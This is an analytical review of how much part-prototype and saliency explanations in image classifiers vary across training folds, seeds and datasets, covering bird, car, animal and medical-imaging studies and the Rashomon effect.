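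Schlinge and colleagues also infer from the drop in accuracy after pruning that background prototypes still matter for classification. The drop was 1.1 points on birds and 0.8 on cars, less than or close to the spreads. Each pruned model comes from an unpruned model trained on the same folds, so the differences within the four pairs would be a better test, but the paper does not report them.

The amount of pruning also depends on the setup. Rymarczyk and colleagues list 1,655 prototypes for ProtoPNet on birds. If that is the count after pruning, pruning removed 17% of the prototypes, whereas the same procedure removed 5% in the common setup.

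### Variation across folds and across datasets

For most properties, changing the dataset had a much larger effect than changing the fold.

| Property | Range of means across datasets | Largest standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, sparsity (%) | 18.3 to 99.4 | 8.5 |
| ProtoPNet, local size | 15.6 to 1,348 | 147 |
| ProtoPool, sparsity (%) | 89.6 to 99.3 | 1.3 |
| ProtoPool, local size | 3.4 to 170 | 51 |
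| PIP-Net, sparsity (%) | 98.7 to 99.5 | 0.9 |
| PIP-Net, global size | 206 to 858 | 137 |

Two of the spreads show large differences between runs with almost the same accuracy. On NICO, PIP-Net's global size was 214 ± 137, while its accuracy varied by only 0.3 points. With four runs, a standard deviation of 137 means that the largest and smallest models differed by at least 237 prototypes. A user could therefore have several hundred prototypes to inspect in one model and far fewer in another that is about as accurate.

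The other case is ProtoPool on cars, where the mean local size was 170, with a standard deviation of 51, although no run could exceed the pool of 201 prototypes. These numbers are possible only if one run had at most about 106 active prototypes per image and the other three averaged at least 192. One of the four models therefore gave explanations about half as long as the others, and the published mean of 170 describes none of them well. Accuracy varied by only 0.6 points.

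The training images and the random choices changed together between runs, so the study cannot separate their effects. The four runs share much of their training data. They also use the same test images, so the spread leaves out the uncertainty from testing on one particular sample. PIP-Net's global size on birds varied four times as much here (858 ± 77) as in the original paper (731 ± 19). Changing folds as well as seeds could explain this, but so could the new setup.

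### Object and background

QuanProto locates a prototype in an image using Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. The highlighted region is the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance. Background overlap is the share of this region that lies off the object. On birds, it was lowest for ProtoPNet and highest for ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues explain that many classes have similar backgrounds, so a model that shares prototypes between classes can easily use a prototype for those backgrounds.

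The ranking seems to change on the animal datasets, NICO and AwA2. Schlinge and colleagues observed that ProtoPool's prototypes focused on the object about as well as ProtoPNet's there, while PIP-Net's focused more on the background than they had on the bird and car datasets. ProtoPool and PIP-Net both share prototypes across classes, so sharing cannot fully explain the change. Only the bird and car images were cropped to the object, but the extra background in the other images would not explain why ProtoPool improved.

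The evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence from birds. Schlinge and colleagues measured background overlap only on birds, because they had no object outlines for the other datasets. Their statements about NICO and AwA2 rely on example images, which show the two most active prototypes. Outlining the animals in a few hundred test images would be enough to check those statements.

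Object overlap, the share of the object that the highlighted region covers, was about a tenth. In the preprint, Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that prototypes focus on parts, but the 5% threshold largely determines the result. If a bird fills half of the cropped image, a region with 5% of the pixels can cover at most a tenth of the bird. The overlap is even lower when the region lies on the background, which explains why ProtoPool had the smallest object overlap and the largest background overlap.

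All models also scored low on QuanProto's variant of the consistency score, with PIP-Net slightly higher than the others. However, this variant gives a low score even to a prototype that reliably marks a single part.

### Do the prototypes differ from one another?

The published version shows the remaining results in charts scaled to fixed limits or to the highest value among the models. This makes it hard to judge how large the differences are, so the values below come from the preprint.

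Contrastivity here means how much the five most active prototypes in an image differ. One measure is the distance between their best-matching cells, in horizontal and vertical steps on the 7 × 7 grid. On birds, Schlinge and colleagues found a mean distance of 4.0 for PIP-Net, 2.0 for ProtoPNet and 0.7 for ProtoPool. PIP-Net also had the largest distance on cars and NICO. Two cells picked at random are about 4.6 steps apart on average, so PIP-Net's prototypes are well spread out, but prototypes can score high on this measure without marking meaningful parts.

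A second measure marks every cell where a prototype reaches at least half of its normalised range and calculates how little the marked regions of two prototypes overlap. PIP-Net scored 100% on birds, ProtoPNet 39.8% and ProtoPool 15.6%. Again, PIP-Net's design nearly guarantees its result. Its scores in each cell add up to 1, so two prototypes cannot both be above 0.5 there.

The third measure is the cosine distance between feature vectors. It was close to 1 for PIP-Net and between 0.00 and 0.03 for ProtoPNet, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool did not learn a meaningful feature space. For ProtoPNet, the low distances are not enough to support this conclusion. Its last added layer produces only values between 0 and 1, so its vectors all point in broadly similar directions, and the model compares them by Euclidean distance instead of by angle.

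Suppose two vectors have 128 entries that vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their cosine distance is about 0.01, but their squared Euclidean distance is about 0.64. ProtoPNet's formula converts a squared distance of 0.64 to a similarity of 0.9, and a squared distance of 0.01 to a similarity of 4.6. The model can therefore distinguish prototypes whose cosine distance is close to zero.

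A fourth measure, entropy, shows how widely a prototype's scores are spread over the test images. PIP-Net had the lowest entropy on every dataset, including 0.34 or 0.35 on birds, cars and NICO. This would be expected if its prototypes respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest.

### Do explanations survive small changes to the image?

The continuity test makes each image slightly brighter, changes its colours, adds noise and blur, and compresses it. The table shows the percentage change in the similarity scores of the five most active prototypes.

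| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 58.6 ± 6.4 | 57.5 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPool | 49.3 ± 10.0 | 34.9 ± 41.0 | 51.7 ± 5.4 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| PIP-Net | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.01 |

PIP-Net was by far the most stable model. ProtoPool changed about three times as much as ProtoPNet on birds, but less than a fifth as much on AwA2. ProtoPool's result on cars depends heavily on one run, in which the scores must have changed by at least 71% on average, compared with at most 23% in the other three.

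Part of the difference between models comes from how they calculate scores. PIP-Net's scores cannot exceed 1, so a strong match can weaken considerably before its score changes much. ProtoPNet's scores keep rising as a patch gets closer to the prototype. If the squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.02, the score falls by 15%.

ProtoPool uses what Rymarczyk and colleagues call focal similarity, which is a prototype's maximum similarity across the image minus its average. If the maximum is 3.0 and the average is 2.8, the score is 0.2, and a drop of 0.1 in the maximum alone cuts the score by about half. This sensitivity probably explains much of ProtoPool's result on birds, because the similarity maps behind the scores changed by 17.3% for ProtoPool and 14.1% for ProtoPNet, a much smaller gap than the one between the changes in their scores.

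PIP-Net also has the most stable location for the best match, a measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores. On birds, the best match moved by 0.05 grid steps for PIP-Net, 1.2 for ProtoPNet and 2.6 for ProtoPool. PIP-Net is trained on pairs of altered views, which rewards this kind of stability.

Class scores sometimes changed even when the prototypes were stable. On birds, the class scores changed by about 6.5% for all three models. PIP-Net's five most active prototypes hardly changed, so the change in its scores must come from weaker prototypes or from small changes that the last layer amplifies. The originally predicted class fell in rank by an average of 0.3 places in PIP-Net, 1.9 in ProtoPNet and 3.7 in ProtoPool.

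### Does the highlighted region contain everything that matters?

Schlinge and colleagues ran the output-completeness test only on bird images. The test adds noise outside a box around the highlighted region. If the box contains everything the prototype responds to, the noise should not change the similarity score. The score changed by 0.03% for PIP-Net, 3.7% for ProtoPNet and 44% for ProtoPool.

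Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the highlighting method works best with PIP-Net. But PIP-Net's scores also barely changed in the continuity test, which altered the whole image, including inside the box. A model that hardly reacts to noise anywhere would pass the completeness test even if the box were in the wrong place. Adding the same noise only inside the box would provide the missing comparison.

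Another result from the same test suggests that the highlighting is unreliable for all three models. The boxes before and after the noise differed by 43% for PIP-Net and ProtoPNet and by 45% for ProtoPool, measured as one minus the ratio of their shared area to the total area they cover. In PIP-Net, the match stayed in the same cell almost every time, so a user could see the highlighted part move even though the model's reasoning had not changed.

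### What else changed with the dataset

The experiments differed between datasets in more than the images. ProtoPNet had ten prototypes per class on birds and cars and ten per attribute on AwA2, but only five per class on NICO. Schlinge and colleagues also cropped the birds and cars, tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, and used a different classification loss on AwA2. The drop in ProtoPNet's sparsity from 99.3% on birds to 60.3% on NICO could come from these differences or from NICO's smaller number of classes. Training ProtoPNet on ten bird species with five prototypes each would show how much of the drop occurs when the images are still of birds.

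## Medical images: small datasets, folds and retrained models

Medical datasets are often much smaller than the bird and car collections. Carloni (2025), in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, attributes the shortage of labelled images to the low prevalence of some diseases, the time labelling takes, and privacy. A single validation set from such a dataset gives noisy results, so researchers often use cross-validation.

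Each fold can still contain very few patients of one class. *MProtoNet* (Wei, Tam and Tang, 2023) used brain scans of 369 patients, only 76 of whom had low-grade tumours. With five folds, that leaves about 15 such patients per fold. One more error among them lowers balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, by about 3.3 percentage points.

Explanations depend even more on individual patients, because a ProtoPNet prototype's picture must come from a training image. Suppose only three patients in a dataset have a certain kind of lesion. Each patient is missing from the training data in one of the five runs, so no prototype in that run can show that patient's lesion. If all three are in the same fold, one run trains without any example of the lesion.

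The seed adds further variation. *MVC-Bench* (2026) names limited data, rare classes, label noise and subtle findings as reasons why a medical model's confidence can depend on its starting values. In its experiments, which used three seeds and fixed data splits, the size of this effect depended strongly on the backbone. The experiments measured how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes and did not examine explanations.

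### Keeping each patient in one fold

CBIS-DDSM, a public mammography dataset, has 3,103 images from 1,566 patients, usually two views per patient. If researchers randomly assigned individual images to five folds, the other view of a validation image would be in the training set about 80% of the time. A model could then classify the validation image correctly by recognising the lesion or surrounding tissue from the other view, and its validation accuracy would overstate its accuracy on new patients.

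This leak can also make explanations look better than they are. A prototype taken from one view of a mass may get a very high similarity score on the other view. The user would then see what looks like a convincing match between two similar masses, when both images show the same mass.

In *On the Applicability of Prototypical Part Learning in Medical Images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues avoided the leak with a splitting function that keeps each patient's lesions in one fold and balances the classes. In each run, they also made altered copies of only the training images. Making the copies before splitting the data would have put near-duplicates of validation images into the training set.

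Splitting by patient does not remove features shared by a hospital's images, such as the look produced by one scanner. A model that relies on these features can do well in every fold but fail on images from another hospital, so only testing on such images can reveal the problem.

### ProtoPNet on breast masses

Carloni and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant masses in CBIS-DDSM images cropped to the lesion. After cleaning and balancing, they had 528 training and 131 test images per class. Each cross-validation run used 210 images for validation and 844 for training, which augmentation increased to 27,852. A random search covered 30 of 2,592 hyperparameter combinations, each with five folds.

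They then retrained the model with the best combination on the whole training set for 30 epochs, pruned its prototypes and tested it. They tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 separately in the same way, with 50 combinations.

| Model | Validation accuracy, five folds (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.3 ± 3.4 | 68.5 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.6 ± 2.6 | 65.4 | 12.2 |

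The ordinary network's accuracy dropped even more, so the drop is not specific to prototypes. Carloni and colleagues say that the small dataset made their models prone to overfitting, but their validation figures were also too high because they took the accuracy from the best epoch of each fold and averaged these five maxima. If each fold had ten equally good checkpoints, and any two disagreed on 10% of the 210 images, this would add about 2.4 points on average. Averaging over five folds doesn't remove this bias, because it affects every fold in the same direction.

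Choosing the best of 30 combinations adds more bias, which nested cross-validation would avoid by keeping the test folds out of the search. The test set also has only about 260 images, which gives the test accuracy a standard error of 2.9 points, so ProtoPNet's lead of about eight images over ResNet-18 is weak evidence that it is better.

The search also determined the size of the explanation, almost by chance. The winning combination had 20 prototypes per class. Another with 40 per class reached 76.2%, and one with 5 per class reached 75.7%. These differences in score are far smaller than the spread between folds, so a slightly different split could have led to a model with 5 or 40 prototypes per class instead of 20.

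Santos and de Carvalho (2024), in *ProtoAL*, included the seed in their hyperparameter search. They trained 540 models on photographs of the retina, using ten seeds for each of 54 combinations of other settings, and reported the model with the best validation result. The ten runs for each combination could have shown how much accuracy and prototypes vary with the seed, but the paper reports no spread.

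### What the radiologist saw

Carloni and colleagues measured accuracy in every fold, but they asked a radiologist to assess only the final retrained model, which had 11 benign and 18 malignant prototypes after pruning. Nobody assessed the prototypes from the five fold models, so the study provides no evidence about whether they were similar.

The radiologist, who had 16 years of experience, gave scores from one to five. She considered 50% of the benign prototypes and about 88% of the malignant ones acceptable. In 20 of 30 test images, the highlighted patch was clinically similar to the prototype it matched. She was satisfied with the explanations for 50% of the masses that the model classified as benign and 89% of those it classified as malignant.

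Carloni and colleagues suggest that a suspicious outline is easy to see in a single view, whereas judging an outline benign requires carefully comparing both views. They acknowledge that one radiologist is not enough, because such ratings are subjective.

The thesis also reports average scores of 2.8 for benign and 4.4 for malignant prototypes, but Carloni weighted each rating by its own value, which favours high ratings. Ratings of 1 and 5 would average 4.3 this way instead of 3.

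### Three mammography datasets, one set of prototype measurements

Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, trained three part-prototype models on whole mammograms from CBIS-DDSM, the Chinese dataset CMMD and the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-Mammo. They split the training data by patient and ran three seeds. The models were ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, which trains ProtoPNet with help from a second network and takes each prototype from a different image.

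BRAIxProtoPNet++ had the highest AUC on all three datasets, followed by ProtoPNet and then PIP-Net. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate the classes. Only CBIS-DDSM had the detailed lesion labels needed to measure the properties of the models' explanations, so it is unknown whether those properties were also consistent across datasets.

| Property on CBIS-DDSM | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
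|---|---|---|---|
| Global size | 400 ± 0 | 400 ± 0 | 90 ± 83 |
| Relevance | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| Purity by type of abnormality | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Coverage of 132 lesion categories | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Agreement with the correct class | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| Overlap of the top prototype with the lesion | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.00 |

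Relevance is the share of prototypes for which at least one of the ten best-matching training patches contains the centre of a lesion. Even by this lenient standard, about two thirds of the prototypes were irrelevant. Purity here refers to the type of abnormality, a mass or calcium deposits. A score of 0.37 means that, even among relevant prototypes, fewer than four of the ten patches show the prototype's most common type.

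ProtoPNet has the highest mean relevance, but Pathak and colleagues warn that the score is unreliable because of its large spread. The lead over PIP-Net is 0.08, about a third of that spread. ProtoPNet's agreement with the correct class is close to 0.5, the score expected if the last layer assigned prototypes to the two classes at random.

PIP-Net's global size varied most. Pathak and colleagues report that one run had 48 prototypes. If the published spread is a sample standard deviation, the other two runs must have had about 36 and 186, so one seed gave the user about five times as many prototypes to inspect as another. AUC differed little between the runs (75 ± 2%).

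Example images from CBIS-DDSM and CMMD give limited evidence about what carries over between datasets. Pathak and colleagues found prototypes of normal tissue or black background for all three models. On CMMD, ProtoPNet also learned several duplicate prototypes of the chest muscle at the edge of the image.

### Five models of the same brain scans

In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring run-to-run consistency because they report explanation properties for each fold. They adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans and trained it to distinguish 243 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 307 of people with normal cognition. They split the scans into five folds by patient. Balanced accuracy was 82% ± 2, compared with 80% ± 6 for an ordinary network with the same backbone.

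Two radiologists rated all 35 prototypes from the five models on a six-point scale. A prototype counted as plausible if their average rating was at least 3.5.

| Property | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global size | 10 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Local size | 5.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Share in a brain region typical of the disease | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
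| Share with a pattern that fits the class | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All five models were compact, but the largest had almost three times as many prototypes as the smallest. The shares are coarse because one prototype changes the result by 25 percentage points in model 5. The radiologists agreed well with each other, so disagreement between them cannot explain most of the variation.

The radiologists found the locations of 15 of 17 Alzheimer's prototypes plausible, but only 10 of 18 for normal cognition. This resembles the gap between malignant and benign prototypes in the breast study. De Santi and colleagues suggest that PIP-Net has to find positive evidence for every class, even one defined by the absence of disease. However, the patterns inside the prototypes scored higher for normal cognition than for Alzheimer's.

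De Santi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between F1 score and local size, and infer that more accurate models have longer explanations. With only five models, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.99, even if the models were independent. They mapped prototypes onto a standard brain atlas but do not report whether prototypes from different models fell in the same regions.

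Together with the earlier results on photographs, these studies suggest that PIP-Net's size is less predictable when there are few classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Global size | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original paper | 200 | 731 ± 19 | 3% |
| Birds, Schlinge and colleagues | 200 | 858 ± 77 | 9% |
| Cars, Schlinge and colleagues | 196 | 514 ± 18 | 4% |
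| NICO animals, Schlinge and colleagues | 10 | 214 ± 137 | 64% |
| Brain scans | 2 | 7.0 ± 3.2 | 46% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 90 ± 83 | 92% |

Averaging may explain part of this pattern. If the number of prototypes for each class varied independently by 50%, the total for 200 classes would vary by about 3.5%, but the total for two classes would vary by 35%. This comparison is rough because PIP-Net can share prototypes between classes and the setups differ. But stable totals on bird datasets are weak evidence that a two-class medical model will also be stable.

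### Explanation quality across folds

Wei and colleagues trained several model designs on the same five folds to distinguish high-grade from low-grade brain tumours. They reported how much both accuracy and explanation quality varied between folds. Activation precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the tumour outline.

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Activation precision (%) |
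|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 86.8 ± 3.2 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| XProtoNet | 87.0 ± 2.1 | 20.3 ± 3.0 |
| MProtoNet | 85.8 ± 4.8 | 71.3 ± 5.8 |

XProtoNet learns a map of where each prototype occurs. MProtoNet sharpens these maps and adds a loss that uses the diagnosis to guide them. The differences in activation precision are much larger than the spreads, so the ranking is reliable on this dataset, though it could not have been predicted from accuracy.

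*MAProtoNet* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports a further improvement of about 4%, with a best activation precision of 85.8%. It uses the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions of the same tumour benchmark, and agreement between these is weaker evidence than agreement between data from independent hospitals would be.

### Saliency maps from retrained networks

In an earlier test of retraining, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used ordinary classifiers (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*). They examined eight methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. They used two chest X-ray datasets, one for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and one for pneumonia.

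For each dataset, they trained two InceptionV3 networks from different random initialisations and compared their maps of the same X-rays. They also compared InceptionV3 with another architecture, DenseNet-121. Their measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), whose standard form for two image regions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}.$$

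Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1, and a score of 0 means no structural similarity.

The two networks in each pair were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia, but their maps often differed considerably. XRAI, which builds its map from whole image regions, was the most repeatable method, and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was the least repeatable. Changing the architecture lowered the similarity between XRAI maps from 0.643 to 0.487 for pneumothorax and from 0.836 to 0.754 for pneumonia.

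Arun and colleagues used an SSIM of 0.5 as their minimum standard. Their supplement contains more informative comparisons, including some between maps that the same network produced for different X-rays.

| Method and dataset | Two trained copies, same X-ray | Trained and randomised network, same X-ray | One trained network, different X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.814 | 0.631 |
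| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.565 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.253 | 0.315 |

For pneumothorax, XRAI passed the 0.5 standard, but its maps of the same X-ray from two trained copies of the network were hardly more alike than one copy's maps of different X-rays. XRAI's map also changed less when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random values than when they used the second trained copy. Much of XRAI's apparent repeatability may therefore come from the image and the method rather than from what the network learned. SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two copies were less alike than one copy's maps of different X-rays.

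Arun and colleagues compared only one pair of model copies per dataset, so the spreads they report show how much results vary between X-rays, not between training runs. The choice of measure may also matter. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation and found that GradCAM gave the most similar maps across architectures.

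A later test with several seeds was more encouraging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that saliency maps vary between seeds, but that its correlations between region scores from different models remained stable after retraining, for both ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. These correlations summarise many images, so the map for an individual patient could still change.

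Other recent medical studies use "consistency" to describe tests that do not retrain the model. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) repeats the explanation process on an unchanged image, and *Evaluating Explainability* varies the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms. Neither test shows whether explanations would change if a hospital replaced its model with a retrained version.

### What retraining means for a clinician

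A radiologist's approval of a set of prototypes applies to only one trained model. Retraining may replace approved prototypes with new ones, even if accuracy stays the same. The new prototypes therefore need their own review, which is feasible for the 4 to 11 prototypes of a PIPNet3D model but much harder for the 400 of a mammography ProtoPNet.

Such a review can find mistakes that don't show up in a model's accuracy. Both radiologists saw enlarged ventricles, a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease, in one PIPNet3D prototype that counted as evidence of normal cognition. De Santi and colleagues removed the prototypes with implausible patterns, and mean balanced accuracy remained at 82%. These corrections would not automatically carry over to a retrained model, which could learn similar prototypes again.

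If the highlighted area in a saliency map moves after retraining, a clinician cannot tell from the maps which version is right. Arun and colleagues note that two models need not have the same explanation, although they consider some robustness desirable. To locate abnormalities, they recommend using a model trained specifically for detection or segmentation.

Clinicians' approval of an explanation does not show that it is repeatable. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, but the method failed several of the tests that Arun and colleagues ran. Clinicians did not see explanations from a model before and after retraining in either this work or the prototype studies, so the effect of changed explanations on diagnoses remains unmeasured.

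## Equally accurate models that give different explanations

Two trained copies of a medical image model can be equally accurate and still highlight different parts of the same X-ray. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) traces the general phenomenon to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film that shows four views of the same murder. According to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Breiman worried that if many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret.

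The Rashomon set contains all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss $L^*$ in that class:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}$$

If the loss is the error rate, the best accuracy is 87% and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model with an accuracy of at least 86%. Nobody can list all the neural networks that qualify, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest in the pool. These networks form an empirical Rashomon set.

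### Why equal accuracy leaves the explanation open

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, and many combinations of evidence can put the same class first. Suppose a beak prototype and a wing prototype of one species have the same similarity $s$ in every image. The species score is $w_1 s + w_2 s$, so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 2, but the first model uses only the beak and the second only the wing.

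Rudin and colleagues give an example from real credit data with 23 variables. Boosted trees reached 72.3% accuracy and a two-layer additive risk model reached 73.8%. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. The additive model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries, a variable the trees hardly relied on.

Noisy labels, such as whether a borrower will default, are one cause of large Rashomon sets. Labels for bird photographs are much less noisy, but Rudin and colleagues note that the sets are also large when classes are far enough apart that almost any method separates them. A species with a distinctive beak and wing is probably closer to this second case.

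### One hundred networks with the same settings

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout. For each source, they trained pools of 100 networks in which only that source varied. In a fourth condition, all three varied. They used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on the image collections CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They used networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets.

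The table shows the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over 100 networks trained in batches of 32. ISOLET, one of the tabular datasets, contains measurements of spoken letters.

| What varied | ISOLET | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
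| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

These spreads largely determine the size of the empirical Rashomon set. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best of 100 networks should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a tolerance of one point, the set would then contain about 3 of the 100 ISOLET networks with different initial weights, about 8 of those with different dropout, and nearly all the Fashion-MNIST networks. A set can therefore be small simply because training often falls short of its best result.

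### Ambiguity: how many images get conflicting labels

Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement about predictions with ambiguity, the share of the $N$ test images that at least two models in the set label differently:

$$\text{Amb}(R_\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, f_i, f_j \in R_\epsilon : f_i(x) \neq f_j(x)\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, although accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point in the pools above. On Fashion-MNIST, ambiguity was typically below 20%.

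An image is ambiguous if even one of the 100 networks classifies it differently from the others, so two networks can disagree on far fewer than half the images when ambiguity is 50%. If each network independently differed from the majority on 0.7% of images, ambiguity would be $1 - 0.993^{100}$, or about 50%, but any two networks would disagree on only about 1.4% of images. Real disagreements cluster on difficult images, so two CIFAR-10 networks probably disagree more often than that.

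*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures disagreement among linear models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It compares the most accurate model with competitors whose accuracy is within one percentage point. Ambiguity, the share of people who would receive a different prediction from at least one competitor, was 44%. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if the best model were replaced by a single competitor, was 17%. Discrepancy is the more relevant measure for someone replacing one model with another.

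On the tabular datasets, varying the initial weights usually produced smaller Rashomon sets but higher ambiguity than varying data order or dropout. Set size cannot explain the higher ambiguity, because a smaller set has fewer chances to include a model whose output differs.

### Top-k overlap: whether two models use the same pixels

To compare explanations, Apicella and colleagues used attribution maps, which give each input feature a relevance score for the prediction. If $I_k(A)$ and $I_k(B)$ are the sets of the $k$ most relevant features in two models' maps, their top-k overlap is

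$$S_k(A, B) = \frac{|I_k(A) \cap I_k(B)|}{k}.$$

In an invented example, an image has twelve pixels and $k$ is 3. Model A gives its highest scores to pixels 2, 5 and 6, and model B to pixels 5, 6 and 9. The two sets share pixels 5 and 6, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Two random sets of three would share 3/12 of their pixels on average, so the chance level is 0.25.

The measure ignores how close the remaining pixels are to each other. Pixels 2 and 9 count as a disagreement whether they are neighbours on the same beak or one is on the beak and the other on a branch.

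Apicella and colleagues compared only pairs of models that predicted the same class, so different labels could not explain differences between the maps. They tried four attribution methods and varied $k$ from 5% to 25% of the features. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had the lowest overlap, and varying all three sources together gave similar results. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. On images, the source of variation made much less difference to the overlap.

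Two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are. With more features, the overlap varies less around this average. This counts against the paper's suggestion that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 features, than on tabular data, where it contains a handful. The type of network could also explain the difference between the tabular and image results, since the two sets of experiments used different types.

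Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, measured such differences for text. They trained classifiers with ten seeds and otherwise identical settings. On average, 40–60% of the most important units, such as words, differed between seeds. They compared sets of important words using the Jaccard distance, the share of items in either set that are not in both. In the twelve-pixel example, two of four selected pixels are not shared, so the Jaccard distance is 50% even though the overlap is 67%. Studies that use different measures can therefore make the same disagreement look larger or smaller.

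Neither study examined prototypes. Pixels have the same positions in every run, so researchers can compare attribution maps directly, but a prototype from one run has no natural counterpart in another. Part-prototype models usually start from a pretrained backbone, so initial weights may matter less for them than for Apicella and colleagues' tabular networks.

### Three seeds and three kinds of map

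A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Most versions add a class token, from which the last layer calculates the prediction. Many researchers also apply that last layer to the patch tokens, expecting the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant". Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this expectation in *The Explainability Illusion*.

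For each image, they compared the average score of the object's patches, $S_\text{obj}$, with that of the background patches, $S_\text{bg}$. They then calculated $A$, the share of images in which $S_\text{obj} > S_\text{bg}$, and used it to sort models into three regimes.

| Regime | Share of images, $A$ | What the maps usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | At least 66.7% | The object scores higher than the background |
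| Unexplainable | 33.3% to 66.7% | No consistent direction across images |
| Inverted | Below 33.3% | The background scores higher than the object |

Of 25 published classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. A classifier's accuracy did not predict which of these regimes it was in. The small version of the DeiT model was inverted, with $A$ at 1.4% and an accuracy of 90.6%. A standard transformer of similar size was aligned, with $A$ at 98.4% and an accuracy of 88.3%. All 41 contrastive models, which learn to match images with captions, were inverted.

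These published models differ in training data, loss and augmentation, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images. Each image was 20 × 20 pixels of random noise containing an 8 × 8 object at a random position. In the contrastive version, the model had to match the object with a vector derived from the same hidden values as the object. They trained 81 contrastive configurations with three seeds each, and 11 of the 243 runs failed to converge.

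In one configuration, one seed led to the aligned regime, one to the unexplainable regime and one to the inverted regime. In another, where the noise level favoured aligned maps, one seed produced inverted maps. The runs that converged performed similarly on the same task, so poor training does not explain the differences. New images were drawn at every training step, so the seed may have changed the training images as well as the initial weights.

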